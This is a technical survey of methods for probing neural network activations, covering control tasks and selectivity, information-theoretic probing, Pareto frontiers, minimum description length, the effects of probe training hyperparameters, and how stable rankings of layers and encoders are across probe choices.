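Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, instead removed from the test data every item that a probe could answer by remembering it from training. On one part-of-speech data set, their figures imply that an MLP probe initially scored about 97% on BERT and 83% on a randomly initialised copy. On the remaining items it scored 84% and 49%. So ordinary accuracy can separate the two networks if the probe can't answer test items from memory. This worked less well for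 predicting whether two words are grammatically linked, where a linear probe scored about 64% on both RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, and its random copy.

### What selectivity leaves out

A control task only measures how well a probe can memorise, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* goes too far in taking high selectivity to mean that the activations encode the property. A probe with high selectivity may still have done some other computation that the network doesn't do. Nor does low selectivity show that a probe memorised anything on the real task.

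Hewitt and Liang compared the errors of ten MLPs and ten linear probes. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns, but they often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLPs had made their own category by combining two separate features, "looks plural" and "is a name". This kind of rule works on new words, so a test for word-by-word memorisation may not detect it.

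A control task also needs something the probe could memorise in training and reuse in testing. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, a 2026 study of how language models count letters, used different words for training and testing, and argued that control tasks don't apply there because a memorised list would be useless. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) computed selectivity under such a split for several tasks about short word sequences. The control probes did worse than guessing the average, so their scores were negative and selectivity was higher than the score on the real task. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels between whole sequences, and its control probes stayed at the baseline. No probe, however large, can predict such labels for a new sequence, so a low control score here is little evidence that a probe has low capacity.

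The researcher therefore has to work out which shortcut is available. For single words it is usually the word's identity, but Belinkov notes that how to build a control for properties of whole sentences is less clear. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted the idea to states from a model's step-by-step reasoning, where the shortcut is a state's position in the chain. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe can learn how often states at each position succeed but not which ones do. All 50 main probes beat this second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on another, so they must have used information besides position.

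### The case for the best-performing probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can train, whatever its size. In their view, probing estimates the mutual information between a representation *R* and a property *T*, which is how much knowing *R* reduces uncertainty about *T*:

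*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activations, in bits, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is what remains afterwards. Nobody can compute the remaining uncertainty directly. But a probe's expected loss on new data, its cross-entropy *H*_q(*T* | *R*), can't be lower than *H*(*T* | *R*), because no probe can predict better than the activations allow. This gives a lower bound:

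*I*(*T*; *R*) ≥ *H*(*T*) − *H*_q(*T* | *R*)

Suppose a yes-or-no label is balanced, so *H*(*T*) is 1 bit. If a linear probe has a loss of 0.6 bits, the activations carry at least 0.4 bits about the label. If an MLP has a loss of 0.5 bits, they carry at least 0.5. Both bounds are correct, but the true value is between 0.5 and 1 bit, so the linear probe gives a worse estimate of the same quantity.

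On this view, it doesn't matter whether the probe "learned the task". A probe that identifies the word "dog" and has memorised that it is a noun still uses information in the activations. Pimentel and colleagues also ask why memorising should count against a probe, since knowing a language involves remembering many words.

The argument supports choosing by cross-entropy, which can rank probes differently from accuracy. Suppose one probe is right on 90% of balanced examples but always gives its answer a probability of 0.99. Its average loss is 0.68 bits, almost all of it from its errors. A second probe that is right on 85% and always gives its answer a probability of 0.85 has an average loss of 0.61 bits. Selecting by validation accuracy would favor the first probe, although the second gives the tighter bound.

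Pimentel and colleagues applied their rule by training 50 MLPs of varying size for each estimate, keeping the one with the lowest validation cross-entropy and measuring it on test data. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits, and the remaining loss was 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. In six of the 11 languages, BERT did no better than fastText, and in Turkish it was worse by 0.13 bits. If BERT's vectors identify the word, as the paper assumes, they contain at least as much information as fastText's, so the best of the 50 probes must have missed some of it. Comparing two lower bounds can therefore rank the representations in the wrong order, even though each bound is valid.

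### Why the amount of information says little about its use

The same paper contains the main objection to its own proposal. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence alone, so they can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. If different sentences always produce different vectors, which is very likely, one could in principle recover the sentence from them, so their mutual information with the grammar is exactly that of the sentence. A perfect probe would therefore give the same result for every layer that keeps sentences distinct, even in an untrained network, and would measure a property of language rather than of BERT.

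An encrypted document, for example, contains all the information in the original, but a reader without the key can't use it. Researchers usually want to know how *easily* a later layer or a simple classifier could use the information in a representation. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction, but they don't attempt one. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) acknowledges a similar mismatch. It ranks probes by held-out cross-entropy, although its main interest is how information is spread across neurons.

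Accepting mutual information as the goal does not remove the need for controls. Pimentel and colleagues used a "control function", which replaces each activation vector with one that depends only on the word. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) finds that control functions and control tasks are equivalent when the control is random, and recommends using either one to choose probes rather than relying on cross-entropy alone.

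### Plotting accuracy against complexity

Choosing the simplest probe can also mislead. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with one-hot vectors, which encode only the word's identity. Across five languages, the simplest linear probes did best on one-hot vectors, because a very simple probe can't use much more than the word's identity, and one-hot vectors provide that in the easiest possible form. A researcher who used only those probes would conclude that one-hot vectors encode grammar better than BERT does.

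They propose training many probes and plotting accuracy against complexity. A probe is on the Pareto frontier if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The area under this frontier, the Pareto hypervolume, gives one number per representation, though they advise showing the curve as well.

In Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech results, for example, with control accuracy as the measure of complexity, the frontier runs from the rank-10 linear probe (97.0% real accuracy, 64.0% control accuracy) to the one-layer MLP with dropout (97.5% and 93.4%). Moving from the default linear probe to that MLP raises real accuracy by 0.3 points and control accuracy by 22 points. The 10-unit MLP is not on the frontier, because the default linear probe is as accurate and memorises less. Zhang and colleagues' rule of keeping the smallest of the ten best probes also trades accuracy against size, but it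 returns only one point on the curve.

The curve depends on how one measures complexity. Pimentel and colleagues used the rank of a linear probe's weight matrix, the matrix's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values, which measures its overall size), and how accurately a probe fits its training data when the labels are shuffled. They warn that the choice of measure affects how much grammar a researcher will find in a network.

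How much a more flexible probe adds also depends on the task. For part-of-speech tagging, small MLPs did about as well as large ones, so the curves were nearly flat. Reconstructing the grammatical structure of whole sentences produced a trade-off between probe complexity and accuracy, and separated the representations better. In English, BERT's hypervolume was 0.57 and fastText's 0.40. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but not in Marathi, where it scored 0.25 against 0.27.

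### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) combines a probe's accuracy and the effort of reaching it in one number, the description length. If a sender has the activations and their labels, and a receiver has only the activations, the description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. A label to which the probe gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, so a good probe shortens the message. But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the description length also has to include the bits needed to convey it.

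The online code does this without sending the probe's weights:

1. The sender transmits a small first block of labels at the full price, log₂ *K* bits each for *K* classes.
2. Both sides train the same probe, with the same seed, on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses that probe to encode the next block, which costs the probe's total loss on it.
4. They retrain on all the labels sent and continue until none are left.

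For example, if 1,000 balanced yes-or-no labels are sent in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600, the first block always takes 100 bits. If the property is easy to learn, the loss per label on the later blocks might be 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 bits, for a total of 100 + 50 + 80 + 180 = 410 bits. If it is hard to learn, the losses might be 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 bits, for a total of 510. Both probes end with the same loss, so comparing their final scores would not show the difference.

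The variational code counts the bits needed to describe the weights directly. The sender and receiver agree on a probability distribution for the weights in advance, and every departure from it lengthens the code. Training minimises the combined code length of the weights and labels, which removes units that would add more bits than they save. On ELMo's first layer, a probe that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units shrank to 55 and 35 for real parts of speech, but only to 272 and 260 for the control task.

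Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with a two-layer MLP. Layer 0 holds the word vectors before ELMo adds any context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control (%) | Online code, real / control (thousand bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, but the random labels took far more bits to encode. Voita and Titov tried ten combinations of depth and hidden size. Accuracy at layer 0 was higher on the random labels in eight of them, but the real labels had the shorter code in all ten. The online code for real labels stayed between 163,000 and 173,000 bits. The accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 also changed with the random seed, while code length clearly separated them.

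However, the two remedies for accuracy rank these layers differently. Description length is shorter for layer 1 in all ten settings, but selectivity is higher for layer 2, both here and in Hewitt and Liang's experiment. Neither ranking is wrong. Layer 1 lets a probe learn parts of speech from fewer examples, perhaps partly because words are easier to identify there, and selectivity penalises layers where words are easy to identify. Some researchers combine the methods. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), for example, checks that its probes shorten the code for real labels but not for random ones.

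*Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) adopted description length because ordinary probe results depend so heavily on hyperparameters. It is steadier, but it still depends on several choices:

- The variational code depends on the distribution agreed in advance, which, as Pimentel and colleagues point out, a researcher can choose to favour particular probes.
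- The online code depends on the learning algorithm, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes, so a badly chosen learning rate can lengthen it.
- Both depend on the number of labels. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, propose fixing a target loss instead and measuring how hard it is to reach.

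Researchers also dispute whether description length is needed for large data sets. Ray Choudhury and Kalra argue that for a simple probe and many examples, the number of bits needed to describe the model depends on the number of parameters and examples and hardly at all on the representation. This term would then cancel out when the same probe is used to compare two networks. The approximation works best for linear probes and may fail for the MLPs that Voita and Titov used. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) gives their interpretation some theoretical support. It proves that the extra code length due to learning during online coding is an upper bound on a measure of the description length of the trained weights.

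### Matching the rule to the question

To show that a property can be predicted from the activations at all, a researcher should keep the probe with the lowest validation cross-entropy, however large it is. The researcher should also train a second probe on the words alone, because without that comparison the result may mean only that the activations identify the word.

A claim that the property is linearly readable requires choosing among linear probes, and a control task can help with that choice. An MLP with its own hyperparameter search then serves only as a comparison, and it can score higher or lower than the linear probe. In *Refit the Probe*, an MLP raised accuracy from 0.804 to 0.852 on one network and lowered it from 0.560 to 0.525 on another that had been trained on a different target.

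For ranking layers or models, description length is the better measure when researchers want to know how easily a probe can learn the property, and selectivity is better when they worry that word identity or another known shortcut explains the scores. The two measures can give opposite answers, so researchers should choose between them before seeing the results. To see how much complexity each gain in accuracy requires, the whole accuracy-complexity frontier is more useful than any single winner.

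When a probe is used as a detector, it doesn't matter that validation accuracy rewards memorising. A detector can legitimately rely partly on a memorised word list, which will keep working as long as the same words keep appearing in the inputs.

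## How learning rate, regularisation and stopping time change what a probe finds

A flexible probe can score well by memorising. A badly trained probe can do the reverse and score close to chance on activations that hold the property, so that the researcher wrongly concludes the network doesn't encode it. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* gives an equation for a probe's expected loss that covers both explanations of a poor score:

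*H*_q(*T* | *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *I*(*T*; *R*) + *D*

*H*(*T*) is again the uncertainty about the label, and *I*(*T*; *R*) is the information the activations carry about it. *D* is the probe's shortfall, the extra loss it has because its probabilities differ from the best ones the activations allow. Suppose a yes-or-no label has 1 bit of uncertainty and the activations carry 0.6 bits about it. A perfect probe would have a loss of 0.4 bits, but a probe with a shortfall of 0.55 bits would have a loss of 0.95 bits, so the activations would appear to carry only 0.05 bits about the label. We can't compute *D* directly without knowing the true probabilities.

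Selecting probes by validation accuracy guards against under-training better than it guards against memorising. An under-trained probe does poorly on validation examples too, so a search will reject it if some other configuration trains well. The risk is greatest when a study uses the same training settings for every network and architecture, or when no setting in the grid suits the probe.

### Gradient descent with two curvatures

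Suppose a probe has two weights, and its loss is

*L* = ½ × 100 × *e*₁² + ½ × 0.01 × *e*₂²

plus a constant, where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the distances of the weights from their best values. The numbers 100 and 0.01 are curvatures, which measure how steeply the loss rises on either side of the minimum. Gradient descent moves each weight against its slope by the learning rate η times the slope. Each step therefore multiplies *e*₁ by (1 − 100η) and *e*₂ by (1 − 0.01η).

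With a learning rate above 0.02, the first multiplier is below −1, so the first weight overshoots by more at every step. At 0.021, its error grows nearly 14,000-fold in 100 steps. At 0.01, the first weight's error disappears in a single step, but the second weight's error shrinks by only 0.01% per step. About 90% of it remains after 1,000 steps (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90), and cutting it to a tenth takes about 23,000 steps. Raising the rate to just below 0.02 helps little, leaving about 82% after 1,000 steps.

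For a linear probe with a squared-error loss and uncorrelated activations centred on zero, the curvature for each weight is the variance of its activation. Curvatures of 100 and 0.01 thus correspond to activations with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. Suppose the small activation separates the two classes well, with class averages two within-class standard deviations apart, while for the large one they are only 0.05 apart. If both are normally distributed, a linear probe that starts from zero weights has these scores after 1,000 steps:

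| Learning rate | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.52 |
| 0.0001 | 0.53 |
| 0.001 | 0.62 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 0.021 | 0.49 |
| Best possible linear probe | 0.92 |

At low learning rates, the large, nearly useless activation still dominates the probe's score. At a learning rate of 0.021, the weight on that activation diverges. Both failures make the property look absent, although a linear probe can easily decode it.

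The probe trained with a learning rate of 0.01 has an AUROC close to the best, even though its second weight has moved only a tenth of the required distance. Its scores are all too small but in nearly the best order. Their small size doesn't affect AUROC, which depends only on order, but the loss would still be high. Choosing by loss therefore penalises slow training more than choosing by AUROC does.

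Real probes have thousands of weights and are usually trained with a logistic loss, whose curvature also depends on the probe's predicted probabilities. The same problem arises because the direction with the most curvature limits the learning rate, while the direction with the least determines how long training takes.

### What standardising, Adam and a converged solver change

Standardising subtracts each activation's training-set mean and divides by its training-set standard deviation. In the example, this makes both curvatures 1, and a learning rate of 0.01 leaves less than 0.01% of either error after 1,000 steps. Standardising doesn't help when activations are strongly correlated. Two standardised activations with a correlation of 0.999 have a curvature of 1.999 along their sum and 0.001 along their difference, so training is slow again if the property depends on the difference.

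Adam is an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Weights on small activations therefore move about as fast as weights on large ones, which makes training less sensitive to scale. But each step is usually no larger than the learning rate, which limits how far a weight can move. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, a weight can move by only about 0.1, while the useful weight in the example has to reach about 7. Adam also rescales weights one at a time, so it doesn't remove slow directions caused by correlations between activations.

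A logistic-regression solver that has converged gives the same result whatever the seed or step size. L-BFGS, a common solver, estimates the curvature from its previous steps, uses that estimate to choose the next step, and stops when the gradient is almost zero. The stopping threshold has to be strict because the gradient along a flat direction is small even far from the minimum. After convergence, a poor result can still come from the strength of the weight penalty or the choice of layer or token.

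### When weight decay and early stopping help

A weight penalty and early stopping both keep small the weights that training learns slowly. A penalty of ½ × α × *w*² multiplies the best value of each weight by λ / (λ + α), where λ is the weight's curvature. In the example with curvatures 100 and 0.01, setting α = 0.1 leaves the first weight at 99.9% of its original best value and the second at 9%. Without the penalty, stopping after 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 gives almost the same result, 100% and 10%.

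These settings help when the slow directions contain mostly noise, as they often do when labelled examples are few. The bilinear probe in Hewitt and Liang's experiments also gained two points from a little weight decay. But if the property lies in a slow direction, the same settings hide it.

The strength of weight decay in AdamW, a common version of Adam, depends on the learning rate too, because each step shrinks the weights by the learning rate times the weight decay. A weight decay of 1 shrinks them by 1% per step at a learning rate of 0.01, but by only 0.003% at a rate of 0.00003. Kramár and colleagues list a weight decay of 0.003, a learning rate of 0.0001 and 1,000 steps as their general settings. Weight decay then shrinks the weights by only about 0.03% over the whole run, so stopping after 1,000 steps probably restrains their probes far more.

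### A sweep of more than 10,000 settings

*An information theoretic view* varied these hyperparameters for MLP probes that predict parts of speech from multilingual BERT in English, French and Spanish. The sweep covered six learning rates from 0.000003 to 0.0001, seven limits on the number of gradient steps, from 1,500 to no limit, and weight decays of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Including different probe sizes, it tested more than 10,000 combinations. The results are averages over four seeds.

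Each probe was scored on Hewitt and Liang's selectivity and on information gain, which is the gap in loss between a probe on randomised activations and one on the real activations. On both measures, stopping before 24,000 steps (about four passes through the training data) could harm a probe, while training for longer added little. The lowest step limit ended training after roughly a quarter of a pass. A small weight decay of 0.01 was better than a large one. Smaller probes generally did better, but probes with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units beat linear ones.

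The paper's correlations also don't support its claim that the two criteria "highly agree with each other". When all the settings are ranked by each criterion, the Spearman correlation between the rankings is 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. The paper calls these values comparable to two "very strong baselines", each comparing an accuracy version and a loss version of the same kind of control. But the baseline correlations are only 0.06 to 0.18, which means that even switching from accuracy to loss changes most of the ranking, so similar values for the two criteria don't show high agreement.

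The theoretical argument that the two criteria are equivalent could still be right. It relies on measuring both by loss and treating the remaining errors as equal, which requires the probe to fit the real and control tasks equally well under each criterion. Hyperparameters can break that condition because a learning rate may suit one task but not the other. Many of the 10,000 settings may also perform so similarly that their ranking is mostly noise. The broad advice to train long enough and use little weight decay holds under both criteria, but the best single setting under one is not necessarily the best under the other.

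### How much of an architecture's advantage is training

Kramár and colleagues give a clear example of a training recipe that suited one probe architecture but not another. They tested their probes on public data sets with the open model Gemma-2-9B. For typical seeds, the best attention probe reached an AUROC of 0.933 and the linear probe reached 0.824. Taken alone, this gap of 0.109 suggests that linear probes miss much of what the model encodes.

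The authors doubt that reading. Their linear probe also did much worse than ordinary logistic regression did on the same data sets and model in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Both probes are linear, so linearity can't explain the difference. They attribute it to their learning rate schedule, batch size, regularisation and other training settings, which they had tuned for probes with at least 10 to 100 times as many parameters.

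Their results for nine data sets include all three kinds of probe. Each attention and linear score is the median over 100 seeds.

| Data set | Their linear probe | Logistic regression | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 0.67 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Justice | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Commonsense morality | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Deontology | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
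| News: politics | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| News: technology | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| News: entertainment | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Short descriptions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Median | 0.815 | 0.951 | 0.983 |

Across the nine data sets, the medians for the attention probe and their linear probe differ by 0.169. Logistic regression closes 0.137 of that gap, or 81%, which leaves 0.032 attributable to the attention architecture. Using means instead of medians gives 77%.

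These percentages are rough, because the logistic regression scores come from another study's pipeline. Kramár and colleagues' linear probe averages over all tokens in a text. If the other study chose its tokens or layer differently, some of the 81% is due to those choices rather than the optimiser. A controlled comparison would run a converged solver on the same averaged activations.

The under-performance also varies widely between tasks. Their linear probe did about as well as logistic regression on the news topics, but on virtue ethics it scored 0.67 and logistic regression scored 0.99. From this probe alone, someone might conclude that the model represents news topics linearly but represents virtues only weakly. On commonsense morality, logistic regression closed only about a third of the gap between their linear probe and the more flexible one, so the more flexible probe seems to have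 a real advantage there.

Trying more seeds would not have revealed the problem, because all 100 seeds used the same unsuitable training settings and could give consistent but wrong results. Even picking the linear probe's best seed by its test score raised its AUROC by only 0.014. The linear probes in the Gemini experiments on cyberattacks may have the same problem.

### Equal tuning for networks under comparison

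A fixed recipe can also favour one network over another. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, a preprint, re-examined a study by Dani and Liebe of networks that detect epileptic seizures in EEG recordings of brain activity. The original study trained the last block of pretrained networks further on unlabelled recordings and compared linear probes before and after. It reported that this adaptation raised AUROC by 36.2 points, on a scale of 0 to 100, for a network called BIOT.

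That headline gain seems to come mainly from a software fault, not from tuning. By default, the released code loads BIOT's pretrained weights for the "before" probe but adapts a network with random weights for the "after" one. It loads the pretrained weights for adaptation only if the user sets an option that none of the supplied configuration files sets. With the pretrained weights loaded for both probes, the gain was −0.6 points (95% interval −3.8 to +2.6). The configuration that produced the published numbers could not be verified in the re-analysis.

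Under-trained probes were a separate problem. The fixed recipe trained every linear probe for ten epochs with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.0004. On the two test patients in the original study, the choice of linear probe greatly changed the scores of frozen networks:

| Linear probe | Pretrained BIOT | BIOT with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed recipe, raw activations | 55.0 | 90.1 |
| Fixed recipe, standardised activations | 79.1 | 88.4 |
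| Logistic regression | 84.0 | 89.1 |

With the fixed recipe, the probe on the pretrained network scored 55.0, which suggested that the network held almost no information about seizures. This was a false negative, because logistic regression reached 84.0 on the same network. The random network led by 35 points with the fixed recipe but by only five with logistic regression. Its activations had standard deviations roughly 3.5 to 11 times as large as the pretrained network's on most of the data examined, which probably let its probe learn faster in the same ten epochs. When the re-analysis rotated the test patients, even the fixed recipe showed no consistent advantage for the random network.

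The re-analysis then searched the same 30 configurations for every network, combining six learning rates with five weight decays. Training ran for up to 500 epochs but stopped early if validation AUROC went 20 epochs without a meaningful improvement. For these tests, the re-analysis split the patients in each data set into five groups and used each group in turn as the test set. The table shows how many AUROC points BIOT gained from adaptation when the pretrained weights were loaded correctly.

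| Recordings | Fixed recipe | Fixed recipe, standardised activations | Best of 30 configurations, raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHB-MIT | +1.9 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| Siena | +9.2 | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| Siena, filtered | +4.1 | +1.9 | −0.1 |

On the Siena recordings, tuning the probe raised the unadapted network's score from 51.3 to 73.6, so most of the original gain came from how poorly the fixed recipe had trained the baseline probe. Adapting BIOT on random noise instead of brain recordings produced 7.6 of the 9.2 points, so most of the gain did not require learning anything about EEG. Adaptation may simply have made the activations easier for the fixed recipe to train on.

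Two versions with more adaptation had gained much more on Siena, 21.1 and 21.5 points, but with equal tuning these gains fell to 2.4 and 3.1 points. The intervals for both included zero, though a modest benefit remains possible.

The main tuned analysis made 18 comparisons across two networks, several sets of recordings, and raw or standardised activations. In 12 of them, the 90% interval for the gain lay entirely between −3 and +3 points, which supports equivalence within that margin. The other six were unresolved, and none showed a clear benefit once the intervals allowed for overlap between training sets. The three-point margin has no clinical basis. Only six comparisons count as equivalent with a two-point margin, and only two with a one-point margin.

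The second network, CBraMod, gained almost nothing from adaptation even with the fixed recipe, provided the probe used the encoder's output with dropout off. The released code instead took activations from a layer meant for reconstructing the input and left dropout on in the frozen network, which randomly disturbed the activations. A linear probe scored 65.4 with that setup and 92.0 with both problems corrected. Correcting only one gave 83.3 or 87.1, depending on which. Tuning the probe's learning rate can't fully make up for activations taken from the wrong layer or disturbed by dropout.

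The re-analysis also calls for caution because the researchers chose the corrected way of reading the networks, and several later checks, after seeing earlier results, although they fixed the rules for each analysis before running it. Even the larger search may not have trained the probes fully. Of the 1,010 selected configurations, 864 were at an edge of the grid, and 428 used the highest learning rate available. An earlier search over 16 configurations put the 18 gains between −4.4 and +0.9 points, and the larger one put them between −1.1 and +5.7, so individual estimates were still changing by several points as the search grew.

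Converged logistic regression, run in two of the BIOT settings, partly addresses this concern. None of the eight comparisons showed an improvement. Five supported equivalence, but the other three, all on Siena, were inconclusive, with one interval reaching +10.8.

In one check of the fixed recipe, the best epoch was the last one in 58 of 90 fits with raw BIOT activations, so the probes were probably still improving when training ended. A selected learning rate at the edge of its grid is a similar warning sign. Neither sign proves that a probe is under-trained, but both are easy to check and are reasons to train for longer or widen the grid.

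### When levels change but trends hold

Changing the training settings does not always overturn a conclusion. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, trained a language model on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. The model saw only the start and end positions of each run, and probes tried to recover the robot's position and surroundings at the steps in between. To separate the model's contribution from the probe's, they also trained probes on labels from a world where the instructions had different meanings, such as "turn right" making the robot turn left. They subtracted the accuracy of these probes from the accuracy of the probes trained on the real labels.

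To check the probe settings, Jin and Rinard removed dropout, raised the batch size from 256 to 1,024 and the number of steps from 2 million to 10 million, and cut the data set from 500,000 examples to 100,000. The general trends held, and all four of their measurements still ended above zero, though two were slightly lower than before. They suggest that larger batches and the lack of dropout brought the probes closer to their best possible fit. That can lower the difference in accuracy between real and altered labels, because a better-trained probe may improve more on the altered ones. Because they changed all four settings together, we can't tell from this check which one mattered.

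They argue that probe settings can strengthen or weaken a measured effect but can't create it, so a positive difference with one setting is enough to show that the model learned something relevant, even if other settings don't show one. This fits the false negatives above, where one well-trained probe outweighed many poor ones. But the argument concerns true average accuracies, while a study only has estimates. A positive difference found by searching through many settings is subject to selection bias, so the researcher needs to measure it again on fresh data.

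## Whether rankings of layers, models and methods survive a change of probe

Many probing studies conclude that one layer, model or method is better than another. That conclusion can hold even if every score is inaccurate. If better training settings raise every layer's accuracy by three points, the order of the layers stays the same. Two layers change places only if the lower-scoring layer's gain exceeds the other's by more than the original gap between them.

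This can happen if one layer holds the property in a form that only a probe with hidden units can extract. It can also happen if a fixed training recipe suits one network's activations better than another's, as in the EEG re-analysis. Sampling error alone can swap two layers that are nearly tied.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree. For *n* items without ties,

*r*ₛ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

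where *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. These invented accuracies show two layers trading places:

| Layer | Linear probe (%) | MLP probe (%) | Linear rank | MLP rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70 | 76 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 80 | 86 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 | 86 | 89 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 | 84 | 91 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 77 | 83 | 4 | 4 |

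Four layers gain six or seven points from the MLP, but layer 12 gains only three and loses first place. The squared rank differences add up to 2, so *r*ₛ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves, is even higher at 0.97. Yet the best layer still depends on the probe. Swapping the two worst layers instead would also give *r*ₛ = 0.9, so it helps to report both the correlation and whether the best layer changed.

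### Seven sentence encoders and 24 probe settings

In *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) tested how much the ranking of sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into one vector, depends on the probe. They compared seven encoders, from averages of word vectors to BERT, on nine English tasks such as judging a sentence's length or spotting two swapped words.

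For each task they trained four kinds of classifier: logistic regression, an MLP, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and naive Bayes, which treats every activation as independent evidence. They trained each on 2,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 100,000 examples. They correlated the seven encoders' scores under one setting with their scores under another, and averaged the correlations over the nine tasks. The table gives Pearson correlations between classifiers over all pairs of training sizes.

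| Classifiers compared | Average correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression and MLP | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Logistic regression and random forest | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| MLP and random forest | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Random forest and naive Bayes | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| MLP and naive Bayes | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Logistic regression and naive Bayes | 0.20 | −0.06 |

Logistic regression results at different training sizes had an average agreement of 0.81, and their agreement with the MLP results was about as high. So for these encoders, adding a hidden layer changed the comparison about as much as changing the amount of training data did. Naive Bayes often gave different results, and reached acceptable agreement with logistic regression only when logistic regression had 100,000 training examples.

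The low figures probably overstate the disagreement somewhat, because Eger and colleagues set any correlation with a p-value above 0.2 to zero. With only seven encoders and a two-sided test, this rule zeroes every Pearson correlation between about −0.55 and 0.55, including moderate agreement such as 0.5.

For each task, the study found the ranking of encoders that agreed best with all the observed rankings. It then scored each combination of classifier and training set size by adding up its Spearman correlations with these consensus rankings, counting only values of at least 0.75. Logistic regression with 10,000 training examples scored highest, with 7.6 out of a possible 9. Logistic regression with 20,000 examples scored 7.3, the random forest with 100,000 scored 7.2, and the best MLP settings scored 7.0. The study recommends logistic regression with 10,000 examples. Across classifiers,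 rankings were least stable with 2,000 and 100,000 examples, although 100,000 was the default in SentEval, the standard toolkit for these tasks.

Eger and colleagues warn that the stable region isn't a "region of truth". Half of the 24 settings used logistic regression or the MLP, which usually agreed, so the consensus was weighted towards their results. A setting can also agree with the majority because most settings miss the same information.

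They used the recommended classifier on Turkish, Russian and Georgian, with roughly 10,000 examples where that many were available. The encoders' results in these languages mostly had zero or weakly positive correlations with their results in English. The languages may really differ, or the settings that were stable in English may not be stable elsewhere. The experiment can't separate these explanations, partly because some of the data sets were much smaller, with only 1,642 Turkish examples for one task.

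### How many examples a comparison needs

*On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to plan the size of a data set. It defines a probing configuration as a task, an encoder and a classifier, and considers two configurations that share the task. The researcher trains both probes on a small pilot data set and measures the gap in accuracy. The method then estimates how much training data would bring each probe within half that gap of the best probe of its kind, because the order can't reverse if both are that close.

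They use a bound from learning theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, a probe trained on *n* examples has an accuracy within

√(2 ln(2*F*/δ) / *n*)

of the best possible, where *F* is the number of different probes in the class. In one pilot, BERT beat a copy damaged by further training on scrambled text by 13.13 points at detecting swapped words. Half the gap is 0.06565. The calculation sets δ to 10⁻⁸ and *F* to 2³² × 769, because logistic regression on BERT's 768 activations has 769 parameters and each can take 2³² values. The numerator is then about 95.9, and *n* ≈ 95.9 / 0.06565² ≈ 22,250. Zhu and colleagues give 22,263, with the small difference due to rounding.

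However, the value of *F* seems to be wrong. If each of 769 parameters can independently take 2³² values, the number of possible probes is 2³² to the *power* of 769. With that value, the same calculation gives a requirement of about 7.9 million training examples. The theory therefore doesn't justify the recommended numbers. They are better treated as a rule of thumb that the number of examples needed is roughly 384 divided by the squared gap, so halving the gap quadruples the data needed.

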